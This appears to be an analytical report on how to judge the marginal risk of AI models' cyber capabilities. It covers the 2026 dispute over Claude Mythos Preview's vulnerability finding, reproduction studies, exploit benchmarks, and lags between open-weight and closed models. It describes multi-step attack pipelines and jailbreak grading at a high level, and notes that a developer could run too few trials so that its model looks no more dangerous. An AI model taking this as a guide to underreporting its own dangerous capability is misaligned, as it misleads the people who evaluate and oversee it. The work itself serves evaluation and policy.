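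European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", that uses existing systems as the baseline. Williams and colleagues explain that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The principle therefore allows no increase in risk, and if a safer system becomes the state of the art, the next one has to match it.

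AI developers could not get the same protection by setting their own allowance to zero. A new railway signalling system usually replaces the old one, so the old system's risk disappears. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system and cannot measure the full risk of either. A new general-purpose model, however, usually joins its rivals on the market instead of replacing them, and the open-weight ones cannot be withdrawn. The reference points also differ, since GAMAB, the railway rule, uses the established standard of safety, while a post-AI baseline uses the most dangerous model that anyone has released.

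### When a fixed baseline is too strict

A fixed baseline prevents creep only if all developers keep to it. Suppose that in the example above, eleven releases by other companies have already raised the risk to 1.7 times the original level. A more careful company's fixed limit forbids it from releasing a model that would be at 1.22 times that original level. Withholding the model deprives people of its benefits, and attackers can still use the more dangerous models already released. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that a fixed standard could hold back a developer whose competitors take fewer precautions, and that companies may be unable to sustain one unless the whole industry or several governments adopt it.

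A fixed baseline can also hinder defenders. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade depends on how much capability the jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily attackers could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools is graded CJS-0, regardless of the other factors.

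A jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell would have received a higher grade in December 2021 than the CJS-0 it gets today because, as Anthropic puts it, "the baseline moved". If the company had kept the 2021 baseline, it would have to treat a warning about Log4Shell as dangerous even though every scanner gives the same warning.

Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding security flaws only when other widely available models cannot easily find them. The company argues that defenders gain more from knowing what to repair than attackers gain from the same reports. It still blocks the model from writing exploits automatically, even where rival models can do this, because that is more useful to attackers.

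Log4Shell is an easy case for a moving baseline, though, because the flaw became less useful to attackers as it became better known. Companies repaired their software, and scanners began to look for the flaw. When the baseline moves because a rival has released a model that finds new flaws, attackers may get the capability before anyone has repaired those flaws. A second model that can do the same thing adds little in either case, even though the danger has shrunk in the first and grown in the second.

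Assessors can tell these cases apart if they account for defences, as the framework of Kapoor and colleagues does. The NIST draft also recommends that developers update their estimates when changes elsewhere make society more or less vulnerable. A moving baseline is much easier to justify when it follows the harm attackers can actually do, not just the models they can use.

A developer can also report results against both kinds of baseline. In the ransomware example, it would report that its model adds $5 million a year to the damage possible with the best available model, bringing the total to $80 million more than in a world without AI. The first figure helps the developer decide whether withholding this one model would prevent much harm. The second is more useful to a government, which can restrict all the models at once.

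A fixed limit can still be changed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommends that policymakers create ways to adapt thresholds over time, including by replacing the measure itself. The recommendation is about which companies a law should cover, but it also suits a limit on risk. If defences improved, a public authority could raise the limit and explain why. Under a purely moving baseline, the limit rises whenever any company releases a more dangerous model, without anyone having to justify the increase.

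## Cyber: whether finding the same flaw shows the same capability

People who say that a new model's cybersecurity capabilities already exist elsewhere often point out that another model has found the same software flaw. How much this proves depends on how much help the other model had. In a long dispute over this point that began in April 2026, several companies tested different models on the same two flaws under different conditions.

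### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent, such as taking over the machine. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The company limited access because it wanted defenders to start repairing the most important software before similar models became widely available. A shortage of computing capacity may have been a second reason.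 The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough capacity to serve customers.

Outsiders could check little of this, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. Two of the repaired flaws became the main test cases. The first was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. One function copied data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit, and an attacker could use this to take over the machine. The second was 27 years old and let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It was much harder to spot because it combined two mistakes with the way very large numbers wrap round and become negative.

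Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program's source code, a way to run the program and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and ran the program to check whether suspected flaws were real. A final copy filtered out trivial reports. The FreeBSD search took several hours and covered hundreds of files.

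The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen findings besides the famous flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

### AISLE's test on small models

AISLE replied within two days. It gave eight models only the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, and told them that the function handled network data and that the sender controlled a particular length field. It asked each model once, without tools, to look for vulnerabilities, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Most of the eight were open-weight, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was closed.

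The models' results varied much more on the OpenBSD flaw, even though AISLE's prompt suggested thinking about numbers wrapping around. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then repeated this check with most of its models and published the results.

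| Model | Repaired FreeBSD function correctly judged safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not tested | C+ |

The six models with three runs each were right about the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they raised false alarms on the version without the flaw in 12 of 18. Three of them called the function vulnerable every time in both versions, so their perfect score on the flawed one is weak evidence that they can tell vulnerable code from safe code. They weren't simply guessing, though, because they described the actual mistake in the flawed version.

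AISLE acknowledged that it had given the models the right function, often with hints, and that they would probably do worse in a fully autonomous search. These qualifications were easily lost when others repeated the result. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, for example, said in one sentence that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes with smaller, cheaper, public models.

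### The same flaws with less help

One objection was that AISLE had shown the models where to look. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this mattered by giving five models the whole file containing each flaw, then only the flawed function. Semgrep ran each test eight times. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 made the right function its main finding in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 did so in seven, but named a different problem first. The other three models almost always missed it. Given the whole OpenBSD file, the models made the right function their main finding in only one of 40 runs. When Semgrep supplied only the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 16 runs, and both usually found most of the OpenBSD flaw.

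Semgrep concluded that none of the models found the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". That is a fair summary of the whole-file test but a harsh one of the function test, where the only hint was the choice of function. (For full marks on FreeBSD, a model also had to explain how large the overflow could be.)

A third company, Vidoc Security, got better results from whole files. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how the company had the model divide the file into chunks, then started a separate copy of the model on each chunk. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD one. Both models only partly identified two other flaws from Anthropic's announcement, in the video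 software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

The way a developer sets up the search can matter as much as the choice of model. But Vidoc had chosen the right file, and it did not report how many false alarms the other chunks produced. The FreeBSD file alone had 42 chunks.

Every company in the dispute had something to sell. Anthropic benefits if customers think its model is exceptional. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell security products that do more than pass code to a model, and all three concluded that the tools and procedures around the model were important. AISLE's reputation became more valuable in October 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere signed a letter of intent to buy the company, according to *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (Deschamps, 2026). Cohere presented the purchase as a way to offer governments and businesses AI security under their own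 control.

### What each test left out

An attack on unfamiliar software has at least five steps. The attacker chooses a target, searches its code for places worth examining, detects a flaw, confirms it is real, and builds an exploit. The tests covered different steps.

| Step | Mythos Preview on FreeBSD | AISLE's first test | Semgrep and Vidoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | People | People | People |
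| Search | Model | People | People chose the file, the model searched within it |
| Detect | Model | Model | Model |
| Confirm | Model | Poor results on repaired code | Not measured |
| Exploit | Model | Described, not built | Not attempted |

Even Mythos Preview had some help. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he wrote the search software himself and switched its target from Linux to FreeBSD. He then used a second program of his own to have the model build the exploit. The model worked alone within those programs. AISLE tested detection, but Carlini said that Anthropic had meant to showcase the exploit.

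The chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models both recognise a flaw every time someone shows them the right function, so a test like AISLE's would give both a perfect score. The first model finds the right function in 50 percent of searches, then confirms the flaw 80 percent of the time and then exploits it 50 percent of the time, so it completes 20 percent of its attacks. The second model's figures for the same steps are 10, 30 and 1 percent, so it completes 0.03 percent.

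Completing the whole sequence also requires putting the steps in the right order, a skill that tests of individual steps don't measure. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how an OpenAI model built a system for testing zlib, a widely used compression library. Trail of Bits considered each of the model's decisions routine, but saw a relatively large advance in its ability to order them correctly "without being handed the steps".

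A model that can do only one step of an attack can still help an attacker who can do the others. Detection alone may therefore give a specialist real help but a novice almost none. Even a model that can do every step may work better with an expert. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

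### What false alarms do to a search

Flaws are rare, so a model that looks accurate on a few examples can be nearly useless on a large body of code. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 pieces of code contain a flaw. A model detects all 10, but it also raises a false alarm on two thirds of the sound pieces, as the small models did on the repaired FreeBSD function. The number of false alarms is

9,990 × 2/3 = 6,660

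and the share of alarms that are real is

10 ÷ (10 + 6,660) ≈ 0.15 percent

If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, checking all 6,670 takes about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. Without the model, the engineer would have to check all 10,000 pieces of code, so the model saves only a third of the work. For half the alarms to be real, the model could raise a false alarm on only about one in a thousand sound pieces.

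The two-thirds figure comes from a single function that closely resembled a flawed one, and AISLE suspected that its prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, but even a rate of 5 percent would produce about 500 of them alongside the 10 real finds.

Asking the same model again may not filter out many false alarms. Three of AISLE's models were wrong about the repaired function in all three runs, and the most common mistake was to claim that a length could be negative. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 67 to 30 percent if the errors were independent, but it hardly lowers the rate when a model repeats the same error.

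Running the program is a better check. Anthropic used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects many memory errors as they happen. It sent Firefox's developers 112 suspected flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. But this check requires the model to construct an input that triggers the flaw, which is harder than describing it. Carlini and colleagues also say they cannot confirm mistakes in a program's logic nearly as reliably. For example, a program may not crash when its login page lets someone in without a password.

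This also affects the price comparison, because AISLE's $0.11 per million tokens was the price of analyzing one function already known to be flawed. An attacker also has to pay to search for flaws and check false alarms, so a cheap model can be expensive to use if people have to do most of that work.

### AISLE's argument for the system over the model

AISLE agreed that false alarms were a problem, but thought that good software around the model could filter them out. To show this, its founder, Stanislav Fort, built a simple scanner that worked without anyone pointing it to the right function. In *System Over Model*, Fort explains that a cheap model first writes a briefing on each file, then looks for flaws in the file, and finally reviews its own findings over several rounds.

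Fort ran the scanner on the FreeBSD file with six models, three times each. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and on the repaired file it did not report the flaw in 17 of 18 runs. These results are much better than those of the first test. But the check on the repaired file counted only reports of this one flaw, so it doesn't show how many other false alarms the scanner raised.

Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest and cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's review, fewer than three per 100 of the kernel's roughly 35,000 files. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, and FreeBSD's developers confirmed some of them. All of these experiments together cost less than $100 in model fees.

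The kernel scan answers well the objection that someone had to show the models where to look. It found previously unreported mistakes, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers either. But the cost leaves out Fort's time and expertise, and nobody knows how many of the remaining findings were real or how many flaws the scanner missed. It was also unclear when he published how serious the best of the new finds was.

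An independent researcher, clearbluejar, then repeated the experiment on a smaller scale. In *System Over Model, Tested*, he ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on an ordinary graphics card. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw he was looking for. GPT-OSS-20b produced 21 findings and left that flaw among 47 uncertain ones.

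The misses were partly bad luck. On later attempts with the same file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14. The researcher then added a filter that asked whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. It cut Gemma's 30 findings to five, and when he fed in the famous flaw separately, the filter kept it each time. He designed this filter knowing the answer, however, and it has yet to show that it keeps real flaws nobody has found before. (He also sells a course on such methods.)

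AISLE's best evidence is its record with its own, more sophisticated system. In June 2026, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reported that the company had found 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three successive security releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In the last of these releases, AISLE received credit for five flaws and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE also found three flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there, and the public record for that period credits each company with three. These finds don't depend on AISLE's word, because the projects' own developers confirmed them.

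This is strong evidence that a specialist company can find serious flaws without Mythos, but weaker evidence about the models themselves, because the number of flaws a company finds depends on how much time and money it spends and where it looks. Fort went further in a forum comment, writing that Mythos was clearly not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than much cheaper models. Testing that claim would require running Mythos and a cheaper model in the same system with the same budget.

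The evidence for Mythos has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, a file-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already examined closely, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the developers accepted only one, of low severity.

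If the system matters more than the model, the capability may be less widely available than the model's price suggests. Anyone can download AISLE's simple scanner, but the company's track record comes from a commercial system that its experts had spent about a year building and running by April 2026. That record shows what specialists can do, but Anthropic was also worried about what people without security training could do.

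### Whether others could build the exploit

Mythos had a clearer lead in writing exploits. Anthropic gave it flaws in Firefox that Opus 4.6 had found. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. A harsh critic of Anthropic, flyingpenguin, objects that the test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences and that Mythos's success rate falls to 4.4 percent without the two flaws it exploited most often.

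*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests on a wider range of flaws, using two academic benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. All the models tested could trigger flaws, but Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process with 21 of the flaws, while no other model did so in the standard setup. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in various programs, Mythos succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, although the ExploitBench team checked the results.

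These benchmarks also test only part of an attack, because the models are given the flaw and have to exploit it. They show that models equally good at detecting flaws can differ greatly at exploiting them. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from about fifteen benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

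Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, though. *MAD Bugs* (2026), by the security company Calif, reports that Calif asked the model for one on 29 March, three days after FreeBSD published its warning and nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Opus 4.6 succeeded after about four hours of work. It had the published warning to start from, and Carlini and colleagues say that it needed human guidance, which Mythos did not. FreeBSD was also an unusually easy target, because the standard protections against this kind of attack did not apply.

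Calif later published stronger evidence in *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026). It reports that in March, more than 25 copies of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model examined over 35 kernel files, and Opus 4.6 checked the results. They produced 39 confirmed findings, three of which became working attacks that took over the machine remotely. Calif's staff steered the work, but this time nobody gave the models the flaws. Anyone could pay to use these models, so a skilled team could already go from source code to a working attack on FreeBSD before Mythos was announced. This is much better evidence against Anthropic's claim to exclusivity than eight small models recognising a flaw in a function they were given, but it doesn't show that the same team could have matched Mythos against a well-defended browser.

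### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence in this dispute can be ranked by how much each shows about whether others can carry out an attack.

| Rank | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone asserts that others can do it | Public statements without a test |
| 2 | A model reproduces a known result with the answer in view | AISLE's test on a single function |
| 3 | A model reproduces it after people have done part of the search | Semgrep's and Vidoc's tests on whole files |
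| 4 | A model reproduces it from the same starting point, and the tester counts false alarms | A scan of the whole unrepaired kernel |
| 5 | People outside the developer find new flaws of similar difficulty | AISLE's record in OpenSSL |
| 6 | They go from an unfamiliar target to a working attack in a test | Calif's work on FreeBSD |
| 7 | Attackers use the capability against real victims | None in this dispute |

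The first rank applies to developers too. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws but could describe few of them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that it could later prove the reports existed on that date. The fingerprints don't let anyone judge the flaws before Anthropic releases the reports.

Nobody in the dispute fully reached the fourth rank. Fort argued that his scanner would have found the famous flaw in a scan of the whole kernel because it examines each file separately. That is plausible, but in clearbluejar's first run on just 50 files, the flaw did not make the final list with either model. A proper test would give both models the same unrepaired code, instructions, tools and budget, and repeat the search several times. The models should also have finished training before the flaw became public. Otherwise the answer may be in their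 training data, a problem that can arise even with an older flaw. The flyingpenguin post argues that Mythos merely recalled a 2007 repair to related code, but it offers no direct evidence.

A higher rank is not better evidence for every question. New finds, for example, show that the model didn't just remember the flaw, but they may have been easier than the original find or taken far more work. Real attacks prove that somebody has the capability, but not that many people do. Attackers also hide their methods, so a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that nobody can carry them out. Anyone who takes a claim seriously only at the seventh rank will do so after the harm has happened.

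The rank of evidence needed depends on the claim. AISLE's narrower claim, that outsiders could find serious flaws without Mythos, needed fifth-rank evidence, which AISLE's public record supplied. A claim that releasing Mythos would give attackers nothing new would have needed sixth-rank evidence, on targets as hard as the ones Mythos could break. Two months later, Anthropic itself relied on a reproduction to defend Fable 5, showing that less capable models could identify the same flaws. Since that claim was only about identifying particular flaws, fourth-rank evidence would be enough, provided the other models received the same code and no more help than Fable 5.

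## Comparing open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model that can find one specific flaw may still be far behind the best closed models in general. Evaluators usually express this gap as the time open-weight models take to catch up. Estimates for 2026 range from about four to ten months.

### How to calculate a lag

An evaluator tests an open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model that does equally well, and subtracts the release dates:

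lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model that equals it

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If the earliest closed model of the same ability was Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, the open-weight model lagged it by 131 days (4.3 months).

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release. The lags found in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) differ by more than two months.

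| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 equalled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, several cyber benchmarks combined | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, general capabilities | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.1 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on whole networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.7 months |

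Test scores are only estimates of ability, so the evaluator also has to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score from each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Under this rule, the average lag between January and May 2026 was four months. It would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed to score higher than the closed model.

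The calculated lag also depends on which closed models the evaluator includes. If an earlier closed model was just as good but nobody tested it, the lag will be too short. The same happens when a company doesn't release its best model, which Epoch AI gives as one reason its figure may be too low.

### What the British and American institutes found

AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking into a website. Eighteen of the 70 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight are meant for security experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, roughly matched Opus 4.5,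 which was five months older.

Both models did worse on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The range called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4 Pro therefore lagged by about five months on the short tasks but by more than seven on this range.

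AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. But the ranges measure something closer to what an attacker needs, since a real attack requires end-to-end capability. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

AISI concluded that open-weight models lagged closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

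CAISI combined its benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then looks for the values that best fit all the results. On its reporting scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task 20 percent of the time, one with 400 more points would solve it 71 percent of the time.

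This method can compare models that have not all taken the same tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe each model's skill. CAISI's own results show that this assumption is weak. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5 percent compared with 65.6 percent. But on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that Anthropic also used, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. The ranking of the open-weight models also varied between tests. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32 percent of the puzzles and GLM-5.2 would solve 39 percent, but the two scored about the same on a private test of software engineering.

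Later in July, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the company published its weights. They did not calculate a lag. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Yet it completed the entire attack in one of ten runs, compared with six or seven of ten for the best closed models.

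Kimi K3 also scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, more than half of Mythos Preview's score, but all of that was partial credit for the earlier stages of an exploit. It did not reach the last and most dangerous stage, running any code the attacker likes, with any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models reached it with 20 on average, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was weakest at the most dangerous stage. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. A model trained on those answers could match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without learning to write exploits. If this hypothesis about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 is right, safeguards on closed models also slow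 down their open-weight rivals.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI also has a cybersecurity-only version of its index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used it to compare the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

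This lag is longer than AISI's lower figure of four months, partly because the two organisations count from different dates. AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release, and Epoch AI counts back from the day of the analysis. Suppose an open-weight model is four months behind on the day it comes out, and no better open-weight model appears for three months. Over that time, the lag would stay at four months by AISI's method but rise steadily to seven by Epoch AI's.

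Epoch AI's general index uses a different rule, which instead shortens the measured lag. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Suppose a company releases closed model A on 1 January and the much better model B on 1 April, and an open-weight model equals A on 1 June. The open-weight model arrives five months after A, but Epoch AI's rule gives a lag of two months because A was still the best closed model until B came out.

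The measured gap between open-weight and closed models also depends heavily on whether the test is public. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in the first half of 2026 were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. Answers to public tests can also end up in a model's training data.

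CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GPT-5.5 led by 6 percentage points (81 to 75). On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it led by 36 (78 to 42). The comparison is imperfect because the tests require different skills and SWE-Bench Verified leaves the best models less room to improve. But it is a good reason to distrust estimates of the lag based only on public benchmarks.

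AISI found that the lag was shrinking, while Epoch AI's average had grown slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Both can be right, since AISI measured hacking and Epoch AI measured general ability over a much longer period.

All these figures describe how long past leads lasted. GLM-5.2 equalled a model from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. In July, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match those jumps.

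### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved model, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI describes it as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 8 December 2026). AISI tested both models on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones (results in Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

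| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: the model starts inside a small company network with antivirus software | 3 of 10 attacks completed | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: it starts outside, without a password | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

On Doing Life, which has 23 steps, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. Mythos 5 never completed the advanced version, but its best run got to step 21 of 23.

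By then Mythos 5 was no longer among the strongest closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run, although a setup error had given them extra starting access. Neither Mythos 5 nor the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had managed to break in, so Kimi had matched the closed models of June but not those of the autumn.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". The lag is closer to five months if measured to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. If Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, would have done equally well on these ranges, the lag to Kimi K3.1 Pro's October release would be six and a half months.

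### What ten attempts can prove

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, so three successes against two do not show that the models are tied. On Doing Life, the standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 3 to 56 percent for Mythos 5. Three successes in ten would not be very surprising from a model with a true success rate of either 10 or 60 percent.

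The difference between the two models is just as uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro's estimated success rate is 10 percentage points higher, but the 95 percent interval runs from 26 points lower to 44 points higher. According to Faisal, AISI acknowledges that it cannot rule out modest differences. If it had counted only completed attacks, it could not have ruled out large differences either.

A statistical test would find no significant difference between 3 of 10 and 2 of 10, but with so few attempts it would miss all but very large differences. By Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, even 7 of 10 against 2 of 10 would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed eight successes. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore shows only that the test did not detect one, which is more likely when the test is small. A developer could make its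 model appear no more dangerous than a rival's by running each of them only a few times.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the models differ by an important amount until the evaluator has enough evidence to reject that assumption. Before testing, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. After the runs, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the difference, usually at the 90 percent level, and declares the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. A test with too few runs gives a wide interval and so fails to show equivalence.

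Suppose the margin is 15 percentage points and both models have a true success rate of 25 percent. The evaluator would need about 140 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of proving equivalence. Successful runs with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each, so 140 runs would cost about $6,000, though failed runs may cost more because they can use up the whole token budget. The Mythos 5 runs would add to this at that model's own price. A government institute or a large AI company could afford the total, at least for a decision about an irreversible release.

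Evaluators can also learn more from each run by counting the steps completed. The two models' averages on Doing Life were only one step apart, which is better evidence of similarity than the number of completed attacks. It is still imperfect, because a model can do well on the early steps and nearly always fail at the last one.

However, many claims that a capability is available don't require two models to be equally capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into the simulated company network three times, which shows that a downloadable model can do so. This would be true even if Mythos 5 had succeeded nine times. Equal capability matters when someone argues that releasing one model adds nothing because another is just as good. Even then, they only need to show that the available model isn't much worse than the new one, which takes about 100 runs of each under the same assumptions.

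### What makes a comparison unfair

More runs won't help if the test conditions favour one of the models, and unequal elicitation is a common problem. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models in its July tests, and believes it slightly underestimated them as a result. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to make sure it had set the model up properly.

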